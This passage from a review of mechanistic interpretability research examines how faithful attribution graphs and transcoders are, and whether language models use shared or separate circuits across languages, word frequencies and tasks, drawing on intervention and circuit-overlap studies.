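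Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with *constrained patching*. They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what each MLP output in the range should be after the intervention, and hold the outputs at those values. The layers after the range run normally. Nothing within the range can react to the intervention, so the effect is counted only once.

The drawback is that some predictions can't fail. If a target feature reads the stream at or before the end of the range, it receives exactly the change specified by the graph's direct connection, because both are calculated from the same linear weights. Seeing "_6 + _9" weaken after suppressing "_6" may therefore confirm only that calculation. The knock-on effects after the range are informative, especially the effect on the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues also treat the model's output as the most important evidence. By this standard, the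 change from 95 to 98 is stronger evidence than any of the changes in feature activations.

The researchers also made choices that could favour a positive result. They typically tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. They also set features to negative values, because setting them to zero often did too little to change the answer. They suspect zeroing was too weak because their features capture only part of the mechanism.

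Constrained patching also keeps the attention weights from the undisturbed run. In the addition prompt, attention carries information about both numbers to the equals sign, but the experiments can't show how it selects that information or whether suppressing "_6" would change what it selects.

For some prompts, the main question is why an attention head attended where it did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model will predict "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" in the first sentence promotes "Sally" in the answer, but not that an attention head attended to the earlier "Sally" because it also followed "Aunt". Lindsey and colleagues found a similar gap in their graphs for antonyms in three languages, where an important interaction works by changing where heads attend.

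### How faithfully the stand-in works

*Mechanistic faithfulness* is the degree to which the replacement model uses the same mechanisms as the original. It is a stricter standard than circuit faithfulness, which measures only how much behaviour the circuit preserves. Ameisen and colleagues tested it by checking whether changes have the same effects in both models.

In one test, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the graphs' influence scores was 0.72. This correlation is strong, but some of it may be automatic because each patch covered the layers just after the ablated feature. The influence scores are also unsigned, so the test doesn't measure whether one feature promotes or suppresses another.

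Another test compared how activations shifted when the same change was made in the 18-layer model and in its corrected stand-in. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 whatever the lengths of the vectors, so most of the error at this point probably comes from direction rather than size. Over further layers, the directions drifted apart gradually, while the sizes could become far off, especially with larger dictionaries.

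The general measurements therefore support short steps in an attribution graph much better than long chains. The addition pathways run from the input numbers through lookup features to the answer, so most of the evidence for them comes from the specific interventions.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can reproduce a network's outputs through a different mechanism. The original network takes the absolute value of each coordinate separately. One input, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, made up 5 per cent of the training data. The network processes this input like any other, but the transcoder learned a single feature for it because using one feature instead of three reduces the sparsity penalty.

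A simplified version with three coordinates shows why this matters. Let the feature output

(1, 1, 1) × max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

On (1, 1, 1), the memorised feature correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first coordinate drops to 0.5, the correct output is (0.5, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The transcoder therefore responds to an intervention as though the three coordinates depended on one another. Olah reduced the problem by also training the transcoder to match the network's *Jacobian*, the table of how much each output changes with each input. In the toy example, this removed the memorised feature.

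Training further encourages shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model that computes a logical formula, that a CLT can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step connections. Ameisen and colleagues' sparsity penalty helps explain this, because it depends on the length of all of a feature's output directions joined into one vector. A feature that writes a direction of length 1 at each of four layers has a joint length of √4 = 2, whereas four features that each write one such direction at a single layer have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore smaller when an early feature produces the later results directly than when the CLT represents the steps in between.

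Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible example in which the 18-layer model completes an analogy with "Denmark". Single-layer transcoders show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The CLT merges the repeated Copenhagen features into early ones, so its graph doesn't show this interaction. The model's last-digit pathway could likewise have more steps than the graph shows.

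In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) applied a Jacobian test to real models. Across 13 open transcoders, they identified features that closely match a single MLP neuron in what they read and write. These "neuron features" account for about half or more of all feature activity in the late layers of most models. They fit the MLP's Jacobian well and tend to reappear when the transcoder is retrained. The other features fit it poorly and vary more between training runs, although they represent many specific concepts, such as two-word phrases, that no single neuron tracks. A graph node that matches a neuron is therefore more reliable evidence about the original computation than one that doesn't.

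### Tests on open models

Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the original experiment. Anthropic (2025) released circuit-tracing software for open models two months after publishing the method, and other groups have since built their own. *CLT-Forge* (2026), one such library, reports a *replacement score* of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. This means about 80 per cent of the influence from input to output in its graphs passes through features instead of error nodes. Some tracing tools now also include attention, and Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring model features, offers one of these from the OpenMOSS group.

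Arora and colleagues also found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track the last digit and the tens digit of a sum, so the similar features in the addition account are not just products of a trained dictionary.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) come closest to a double dissociation in *Modular Arithmetic*, which studies sums of three-digit numbers in several open models. They looked for MLP neurons whose activations depend on the digits in one position, such as the units, then copied those neurons' activations from one sum into another. For example, copying the units neurons' activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer from 578 to 573.

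The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on 200 pairs of sums, in percentage points of probability. The last column is the share of cases in which the intended number became the model's answer.

| Neurons swapped | Lost by the original answer | Gained by the intended answer | Largest gain by another mix of the two answers | Answers flipped as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 78.9 | 30.9 | 10.6 | 51% |
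| Tens | 57.3 | 22.8 | 4.6 | 33% |
| Hundreds | 77.0 | 45.6 | 5.0 | 68.5% |

Each swap mostly favours the intended digit. This pattern holds in the model's answers, in every direction and over many sums, so it provides much of the evidence that the 36 + 59 experiment lacks. But the separation is far from clean. In each row, 25 to 30 points went to numbers that are not a mix of the two answers, so the swaps also disrupted the calculation. The groups of neurons are also very large, and together contain about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in the layers concerned. Baeumel and colleagues tried several cutoffs for including neurons in a group and reported the best one for each group.

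The main experiments also used only sums without carries. In such sums, each digit of the answer depends on just two digits of the input, while in 36 + 59 the last digits also affect the tens digit. Baeumel and colleagues report from a supplementary experiment that sums with carries use the same mechanisms. They describe one group of neurons per digit, while Ameisen and colleagues describe one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Both studies find a separate computation for the last digit. Their accounts of the rest differ, either because the models differ or because each method finds the kind of unit it is designed to detect.

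In a third account, the model represents numbers as points on a helix and adds them by something like trigonometry. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from five organisations, point out that attribution graphs show lookup features instead of this structure. They suggest that transcoders can "shatter" a smooth geometric arrangement into many separate features, so the addition circuit may look like a lookup table partly because of the transcoders. They also stress that an attribution graph describes only one calculation, such as 57 + 39, so a general method for addition has to be inferred from many graphs.

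Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, applied circuit tracing to five Qwen3 models with better controls. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because "accountant" will follow. They found features for the planned word, and suppressing them made "an" less likely. When a model had failed to choose "an", multiplying these features' activations by 5 made "an" more likely, while boosting random features did not.

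They then repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, which leaves only the direct effect on the output. The effects became much weaker, so the planned word must act largely through other features, as the graph had indicated. This tests the knock-on effects that constrained patching leaves in doubt. A similar test for addition would be to suppress "_6 + _9" with the features for sums ending in 5 frozen, and check whether the last digit still changes.

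Their results also show the limits of generalising from one model. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often picks a rhyme before starting a line of verse, then writes the line to lead up to it. The Qwen3 models also often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones rarely wrote the line to lead up to it.

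## Whether different languages use separate circuits

A model that answers the same question in English, French and Chinese must read and write different words in each language, but the computation in between could be the same. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in the three languages. The attribution graphs suggest a shared computation with language-specific parts at the input and output. Some features are active in only one language, which alone might have suggested three separate circuits.

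### Two counts from the same prompts

Each graph combines an operation (finding the opposite), an operand (small) and a language. Features for smallness and features for opposites together activate features for largeness, which fire in many languages. Other features detect the language, for example from an opening quotation mark in French text, and help produce the right word.

Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 are active on all three prompts, but only 10 appear in all three pruned graphs. The activation count suggests that the languages share most of the computation, while the graph count suggests that each language relies largely on its own features.

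The counts differ because a feature is active if it fires at all, but stays in a pruned graph only if it has enough influence on the answer. Suppose the cutoff is 1 per cent of the total influence, and a feature supplies 3 per cent in French and Chinese but 0.5 per cent in English. It is active in all three languages but missing from the English graph. Ten of the 27 features are active in all three languages but fall below the cutoff in at least one. The languages may use these features to different degrees, but the cutoff makes a feature look absent where its influence is only smaller.

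Neither count measures how much of the whole computation is shared, because both leave out the language-specific features. They include only the 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues had already sorted into multilingual groups, partly because these features fire on text in many languages.

### Swapping the operation, the operand and the language

Lindsey and colleagues then replaced each ingredient in turn:

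| Ingredient | Features suppressed | Features added | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Opposites | Synonyms, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Smallness | Heat, from an English prompt about "hot" | An opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | The prompt's language | Another language | A word for "large" in the new language |

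The first two swaps are the best evidence for a shared computation. In both, the model gave a suitable French word after features from an English prompt were swapped into a French one, so the later steps that produce French can use the same signals as those that produce English. If French had its own circuit for opposites, the English features should have done nothing useful, or perhaps made the model answer in English.

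The language swap shows that the output language can change while the meaning stays the same. The model could do this without a gate that routes between pathways. Suppose each word gets 2 points for having the right meaning and 2 for being in the right language. On the French prompt, "grand" scores 4, while "big" and "froid" (cold) score 2 each. Changing the language to English makes "big" the winner, and changing the meaning to cold makes "froid" the winner. In this example, the language features specify the word's language as part of its content and do not choose between pathways.

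The synonym swap also required unnaturally strong activations. Lindsey and colleagues raised the synonym features to six times their activation on the synonym prompt, and the answer changed at about four times. An edit this strong could work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, but the answer changed at about the same strength in all three languages, which would be a coincidence if the languages used separate circuits.

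The graphs also don't show how the features for opposites turn "small" into "large", because this step depends on where attention heads attend. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) reexamined the French prompt by breaking attention scores down into pairs of features. They found that a limited set of heads carries the effect of "small" on "large". When they suppressed the features for opposites in the signal that determines where these heads attend, the model answered "petit" (small) or a near-synonym such as "faible" (weak) instead of "grand". This confirms the missing step in French. Repeating the experiment in English and Chinese would show whether the same heads carry the effect in those languages.

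### Overlap across translated paragraphs

To look beyond antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many subjects into French and Chinese. They recorded every feature that fired anywhere in each version and calculated the intersection over union for each pair of languages, layer by layer. As a baseline, they did the same for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, because some features would fire on almost any text.

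Features in the first and last layers were highly language-specific, while translations shared many more features in the middle layers. Overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Anthropic says the larger model shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller one does.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found a similar pattern in small models they trained on five languages. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread across the languages. A feature that fires in only one language scores 0, one that fires equally in two scores 0.43, and one that fires equally in all five scores 1. In 12-layer models, the average score was highest in the middle layers, whether English made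 up 20 or 90 per cent of the training text. In a four-layer model, the score was about the same in every layer, so the pattern may require more layers.

These results also depend on the dictionary. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English text represent both language-specific features and cross-language patterns poorly. If the dictionary lacks a French feature, that feature can't count as a difference between French and English, so the languages could look more alike than they are. Harrasse and colleagues avoided this problem by training their transcoders on equal amounts of text in each language.

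### Damaging one language at a time

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) looked for features that languages do not share in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They scored each feature by its mean activation in one language minus its average across nine others. Removing a language's two top-scoring features from the residual stream at one layer made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and affected the others far less. *LangFIR* (2026) reports the same selective effect in Llama 3.1 8B for languages including Polish and Chinese.

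Some of these features respond to context as well as to individual words. When Deng and colleagues put a French or Korean noun after the start of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish features became more active on the noun and the features for the noun's own language became less active. A feature can also rank highly for more than one language. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, which explains why removing the French features sometimes harmed the model's Spanish too.

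If removing French features harms only French and removing Korean features harms only Korean, the languages may have separate circuits, or they may share a computation with language-specific input and output, as in the toy model's shared design. Prediction error can't distinguish these explanations, because it rises even if the model still computes the right concept but expresses it in English. A better test would be to ask factual questions in French after removing the French features and accept correct answers in any language.

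In the model's last layers, Harrasse and colleagues set one language's features to zero and added another language's features, taken from a translated prompt. The right word in the new language rose in the model's ranking, but making it the top answer usually required changing other features too or trying a range of strengths.

### Language or alphabet

A feature that fires on Chinese but not on English might be tracking the language or only its characters. Serbian allows a clean test because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and software can convert one to the other without changing a word. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, compared the features active at the end of 300 sentences in Gemma 3 27B, averaging the overlap over all layers:

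| Pair of sentences | What they share | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Language, wording, meaning | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Language, script, meaning | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Script, meaning | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Meaning | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | Nothing | 0.13 |

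Changing the script made less difference than rewording the sentence. In a smaller study, *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) found that the overlap between the two scripts rose from 0.50 in a model with 270 million parameters to 0.65 in one with 27 billion. Karne acknowledges that overlap alone doesn't show that the shared features cause the model to understand both scripts.

Script still matters for individual features. Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described the content. In a late layer, these features failed to fire on 25.6 per cent of the Serbian versions in Latin letters and 34.6 per cent of those in Cyrillic, compared with 7.3 per cent of English paraphrases. The English figure may be too low because Karne selected only features that fired on the original English sentence, but this doesn't affect the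 comparison between scripts. Serbian Cyrillic is probably the rarest of these forms in the training data. A feature can therefore look language-specific because it is less reliable on unfamiliar text.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They looked for neurons and SAE features that fire mainly in one language, first with text in its normal script and then with the text converted to Latin letters. The overlap between the two sets was typically below 0.3, and the set for the converted text shared almost nothing with the English set. Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the sets much less. Many supposed language features therefore seem to depend more on written form than on grammar.

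The two studies are compatible because Karne counted all active features, while Verma and colleagues counted only those selected for being language-specific. Suppose each version of a sentence activates 100 features, and 84 are active in both. The overlap is 84/116, or 0.72. If the selection picks out the 16 features unique to each version and only 4 of the shared ones, the overlap among the selected features is 4/36, or 0.11.

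Karne also objects that machine conversion makes text less natural as well as changing its script. Verma and colleagues found that larger models can translate such text fairly well, so the features probably don't differ only because the models can't read it. But a model can understand text it has rarely seen, so Serbian remains the cleaner test.

### Attention heads that control the script

The closest result to literal routing concerns the choice of script. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same Hindi questions in Devanagari, Hindi's usual script, and in Latin letters. When they copied the outputs of five late attention heads from the Devanagari run into the Latin one at every step, the model answered in Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Copying five random heads never changed the script. They also tested heads chosen for their effects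 on Hindi or Arabic in other languages, including Russian and Greek. Copying these heads' activations from prompts in each language switched the script in most of these languages.

Gurgurov and colleagues call these heads a gate, but the heads may simply raise the scores of Devanagari characters, much as a language feature might raise the scores of French words, rather than select a pathway. Setting the top ten heads to zero switched only 20 per cent of Devanagari answers to Latin letters, so other components can usually maintain the script without them. The heads do show that many languages can share a control signal, even though that signal makes their output look different.

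### Whether models work in English

Shared middle layers could mean that the model translates everything into English first. Much of the evidence for this comes from the *logit lens*, which applies a model's final scoring step to an intermediate layer to see which word scores highest there. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues used it on Llama 2 and found that an English word often scored highest in the middle layers, followed by a word in the target language in later layers.

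*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens with two other methods on the same activations. The tuned lens first applies a learned correction that makes each layer resemble the final layer, and the other method finds which language's typical activations are closest. The logit lens gave English the most probability, while the other methods gave more to the languages of the task. The tuned lens isn't neutral either, because its correction may pull the result towards the final answer. The results also differed between models when the task was to translate between two non-English languages. Llama 2 kept considerable probability on English words, but the more multilingual Apertus kept much less.

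The logit lens can make a feature shared across languages look English even when the model isn't translating from English. Suppose a feature for largeness adds 3 to the score of "big" and 2 to that of "grand", and a later French feature adds another 2 to "grand". The lens shows "big" before the French feature acts, but the final answer is "grand". Lindsey and colleagues found a similar imbalance in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its multilingual features for largeness often have stronger direct effects on English words, while other languages rely more on features for saying a word in that language. The features for English quotation marks work mostly by suppressing features that would otherwise inhibit the English word. English is therefore the default output, although the features for the meaning are not specific to English.

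Models can also develop shared layers without training on English. Harrasse and colleagues trained a model only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and its features were still most multilingual in the middle layers.

For the antonym prompts, the evidence indicates that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses largely shared computation with language-specific input and output, and that its default output language is English. Only the parts that detect the language and choose the word could accurately be called "separate circuits." Zhang, Yu and colleagues also found some evidence of sharing in grammar, with models using the same circuit for a grammatical process that English and Chinese have in common.

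## Different circuits for different words and tasks

French and English text activate different features even where a model uses much the same computation for both. For smaller changes to the input, it is also unclear whether the computation differs. A model might use one circuit for common words and another for rare ones, or one for grammar and another for arithmetic. Researchers usually test this by searching automatically for a circuit in each condition and comparing the results. They can measure *structural overlap*, the share of connections the circuits have in common, or do a *transfer test*, in which they run one condition's circuit on the other condition's inputs.

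Overlap with a reference circuit is a less reliable measure of a circuit than how well it preserves the model's behaviour. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, compared two gradient-based ways of finding circuits in GPT-2 small. Both recovered most of the heads and MLP layers in the reference circuits, but one produced circuits that preserved the model's behaviour better. For example, if a task needs ten connections in a row and a circuit has nine of them, the overlap is 0.9 but the circuit can't perform the task.

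### Copying common and rare words

Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied only the frequency of the words. The model reads five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. All the words in a sequence came from the same band, one of four defined by word frequency in the models' training text. Rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalised, so the bands contained only lower-case words and had the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, drew on all four bands in proportion to each word's frequency.

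They tested five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The four larger models copied the right word at least 93 per cent of the time in every condition, but the smallest did so only 30 to 67 per cent of the time. For each model in each of the five conditions, they ran three circuit searches on freshly sampled sequences, which gave 75 circuits.

The search algorithm, ACDC, treats attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and the connections between them as edges:

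1. Run the model on a normal sequence and on a corrupted one, in which random words replace the repeated five.
2. Replace what one edge carries with its value from the corrupted run.
3. If the model's predictions change by less than a threshold, leave the edge cut. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Go on to the next edge, with all the earlier cuts still in place.

The circuits contained 31 per cent of the edges in the smallest model and 3 per cent in the largest. To see what they shared, Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in all five conditions' circuits as a *core*. They then added one band's remaining edges to the core and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

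| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

In the largest model, circuits from two searches within the same band have an overlap of 0.39, and circuits from different bands have an overlap of 0.37. The effect of the band is statistically reliable in every model, but it is tiny compared with the variation between searches. With only one search per band, there would be no within-band overlap for comparison, and the low overlap between bands would look like strong evidence for different circuits.

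The gains followed the same pattern. Adding edges from one band's circuit helped almost as much on the other bands as on its own, while adding the same number of random edges gained at most 3 points. Makou and colleagues call the mismatch *phantom specialization*, meaning that the circuits look specialised but are not.

They describe the added edges as specific to one band, but that description is probably too narrow. In every model, adding these edges closes the whole gap between the core and the full circuit on the band's own words, yet they also report that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The simplest explanation is that the test added all of a circuit's edges outside the core. It would then show that whole circuits transfer, which is still the important point.

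The strict core recovers 71 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 per cent in the largest. The edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in all models above 70 million parameters.

Circuits transferred better from rare words to common words than the other way round. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92 per cent on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 72 per cent on rare ones. Averaging over all pairs of bands partly hides this difference. The rare-word circuits are somewhat larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits, so processing rare words seems to use largely the same part of the network, plus a little more.

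Word frequency does affect when the model reaches its answer. The logit lens shows this happening 61 to 72 per cent of the way through the layers for common words and 78 to 90 per cent for rare ones. The model can therefore process two conditions differently without using separate circuits.

### Why a search can find several circuits

When a model has redundant parts, ACDC's result can depend on the order in which it tests them. In the earlier max(A, B) model, either part is enough, so ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. The two possible circuits share no edges, yet both reproduce the output perfectly.

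Even when the search order is the same, small differences in the inputs can change which edges the search keeps. Suppose the threshold is 0.00063, and cutting A changes the predictions by 0.0006 on one sample of sentences and 0.0007 on another. The first search discards A and has to keep B, while the second keeps A and can discard B. An independent ranking of the edges by importance supports this account. Edges found in only one condition mostly ranked close to the cutoff or below it, while core edges ranked well above it.

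In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in MLPs small enough that they could list every possible explanation. They trained the networks on logical functions and tried two strategies. One was to find a circuit and then interpret it, and the other was to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. According to Makou and colleagues' summary, many circuits had zero error, a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

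A network for "exactly one of x and y is 1" illustrates both kinds of ambiguity. Let two hidden units, n₁ and n₂, each compute "x or y", and let n₃ compute "x and y". The output is max(n₁, n₂) − n₃. The circuits {n₁, n₃} and {n₂, n₃} are both perfect, with an overlap of 1/3. Each circuit also has at least two interpretations that no input can distinguish. It may be computing the logical expression "x or y, but not both", or it may be counting, where n₁ or n₂ means "at least one", n₃ means "at least two", and the difference means "exactly one".

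In Pythia, removing any one circuit's edges left the model correct at most 0.44 per cent of the time. The rest of the network therefore has no complete route for copying, so the alternatives are more like variations on a shared core than separate circuits. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them select. This takes a lot of computation, since their 75 searches took about 736 hours of GPU time.

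Pooling models of different sizes can also be misleading. Across all five models, the share of edges in the core had a correlation of 0.96 with circuit size, but within each model the correlation averaged 0.01. The pooled correlation came from differences between the models, not from word frequency.

### Scoring edges or whole nodes

Many studies find circuits made of edges but test them by keeping whole nodes. Suppose a head sends its output to three later components and the circuit includes only one of those edges. Edge-level scoring keeps that edge and corrupts the other two, whereas node-level scoring keeps all three and so lets information flow along edges outside the circuit.

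In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core scores about 12 per cent at the edge level and about 97 per cent at the node level, so a researcher who used node-level scoring would conclude that the core is nearly the whole mechanism. Node-level scoring inflates the score by 85 points in this model and by 22 points in the smallest model.

Comparing only nodes can also hide differences between circuits. If two circuits use the same 20 heads but connect them through entirely different edges, their node overlap is 1 and their edge overlap is 0. The claim that two conditions share heads may still be true and useful, but it is weaker than the claim that they share a circuit.

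### A test with two known mechanisms

The word-frequency result would mean little if these methods could never detect separate circuits. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task where a cue determines which of two rules applies. Under one rule, the right answer is whatever followed the same word earlier in the prompt. Under the other, it comes from a fixed table that the model memorised in training.

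In six of the seven models that learned both rules, removing the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorised rule, while removing the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse. This double dissociation showed, before any search, that the rules depend on different components.

The searches detected the difference in all six models. Circuits from repeated searches on the same rule overlapped by 0.79, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with about 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. The edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The cue resembles a gate because it determines which rule supplies the answer, but the experiment did not test how the cue selects a rule, only whether the rules use different components.

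This is a favourable case, with tiny models and rules chosen to be very different. A partial separation inside a large model would be harder to detect. The word-frequency test could reliably detect a band's advantage on its own words only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

A small advantage of this kind did appear, between 1.6 and 2.9 points. Makou and colleagues attribute it to resampling ablation, because it disappeared under zero ablation. But in the three largest models, zero ablation reduced the gains to less than half a point on every band, which left almost nothing to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in these models was 5 to 7 points, though it was not statistically significant. Some slight specialisation is therefore still possible.

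Their second task was subject-verb agreement with common and rare nouns. Circuits again transferred well between the two bands, and each band's circuit had an advantage of 0.2 to 1.9 points on its own nouns. Rare nouns did not have larger circuits this time, and the difference between the two directions of transfer reversed in four of the five models.

These circuits are limited as evidence about features mainly because their smallest units were connections between whole heads and MLP layers. Suppose a head reads common words along one direction and rare words along another, and copies both. The circuits for the two bands would contain the same edges and transfer perfectly, even though different features are active. The edges also apply to every token position at once, so the experiment can't rule out that the bands use the same connections at different positions.

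### Grammar and other uses of language

Different tasks are more likely than different words to have different circuits. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) tests an idea from neuroscience, where some researchers argue that the human brain has a network for language itself, separate from the areas for reasoning and other kinds of thought. The paper compares *formal* tasks, which concern the form of language, with *functional* tasks, which use language for something else. Formal tasks include making a verb agree with its subject and forming the plural of a made-up word. Functional tasks include recalling a capital city and tracking which box holds an apple.

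The study covered five formal and five functional tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, it used gradient estimates to rank the edges and took the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. The median overlap between circuits was 0.15 for two formal tasks, 0.11 for two functional tasks, and 0.11 for one of each. By this measure, there is no distinct formal network, because the circuits for formal tasks overlap only slightly more with one another than with those for functional tasks.

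These scores are hard to interpret without knowing the sizes of the circuits. The verb-agreement circuit had 0.71 per cent of the model's edges on average, and the circuit for recalling the colours of objects had 3.00 per cent. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only 0.24 (0.71/3.00). Two random circuits of these sizes would have an overlap of about 0.006, so an overlap of 0.11 is far above chance. Much of the overlap comes from MLP layers, all of which appear in every circuit.

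Hanna and colleagues also measured *cross-task faithfulness*, the transfer test for tasks. They ran the model on task B and kept only the edges in task A's circuit, giving every other edge its value from a corrupted B input. Only the list of edges comes from task A. The score is

F = (m_circuit − m_corrupted) / (m_full − m_corrupted)

where each m is the model's average preference for the right answer, with only the circuit intact, on corrupted inputs, and with the full model. A score of 1 means that A's circuit does task B as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the model on corrupted inputs.

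The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks. Between formal and functional tasks, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Grouping tasks by which circuits performed them best put all the formal tasks in one cluster. The grouping was even clearer with circuits built from whole nodes or individual neurons, so it does not depend on using edges.

However, the medians are very low even within the same kind. On verb agreement, the corrupted input reverses the right answer, so a score of 0 means a strong preference for the wrong verb. If the model's preference is 0.7 on normal inputs and −0.7 on corrupted ones, a circuit with no preference scores 0.7/1.4 = 0.5, and a circuit that scores 0.11 still clearly prefers the wrong verb. Formal circuits are more alike in what they can do than their overlap suggests, but a typical one can't perform another formal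 task.

### Calculation and language

Hanna and colleagues' tasks differ in vocabulary and format as well as in the ability they require. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, controlled for this by giving models the same calculation in digits ("2 * 1 + 3") and in words ("two times one plus three"). In another task, the model only had to spell out the expression. The table shows how well circuits with 2.5 per cent of the edges in Qwen3-8B performed each task, using the same measure as above:

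| Circuit found on | Calculation in digits | Calculation in words | Spelling out | Verb agreement | Naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Calculation in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Naming a category | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

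The two calculation circuits are interchangeable, so how the numbers are written makes little difference, but neither works for verb agreement. Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language circuits are largely separate. The broad pattern held in the other four models and with larger circuits.

In the opposite direction, the verb-agreement circuit scores 0.24 on calculation, 40 per cent of the calculation circuit's own score. The score compares the answer to the original calculation with the answer to a different one, which serves as the corrupted input. If the model is equally sure of both answers, 0.5 means no preference, so the verb-agreement circuit would still favour the wrong answer and the calculation circuit would only just favour the right one. Kisako and colleagues divide by this weak score in their heatmaps, which makes the transfer look much better than it is. They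 warn of this, and also report results for circuits that score at least 0.85 on their own task, where the separation is clearer.

They also looked for a link between the structure of sentences and the structure of expressions. In one task, the model had to identify which part of an expression to calculate first. In another, it had to identify the main word in the innermost phrase of a sentence. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for each task scored below 0.2 on the other task. This is weak evidence against shared parsing, because even the calculation circuit scored only 0.36 on the expression task, about the same as a circuit for choosing "he" or "she". The model may not parse an expression as a separate step when it calculates.

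The language tasks do not form a single group either. The circuit for naming a category scored 0.07 on verb agreement and 0.08 on pronouns, far below its 0.29 on calculation. The results are clearer evidence of different circuits for different tasks than of a general division between arithmetic and language.

### When overlap and transfer are both low

If two circuits share few edges and neither performs the other's task, each lacks something the other task needs, but they could still share the most important step. Suppose two tasks both depend on one edge, s, and each also needs 20 edges of its own to read the input and produce the right kind of answer. Removing s would destroy both abilities, even though the circuits share only 1 of their 41 edges (an overlap of 0.02) and neither can perform the other's task at all.

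Kisako and colleagues similarly suggest that a few shared edges may account for much of the model's performance on several tasks. An overlap score counts each edge once, regardless of how much it contributes to performance.

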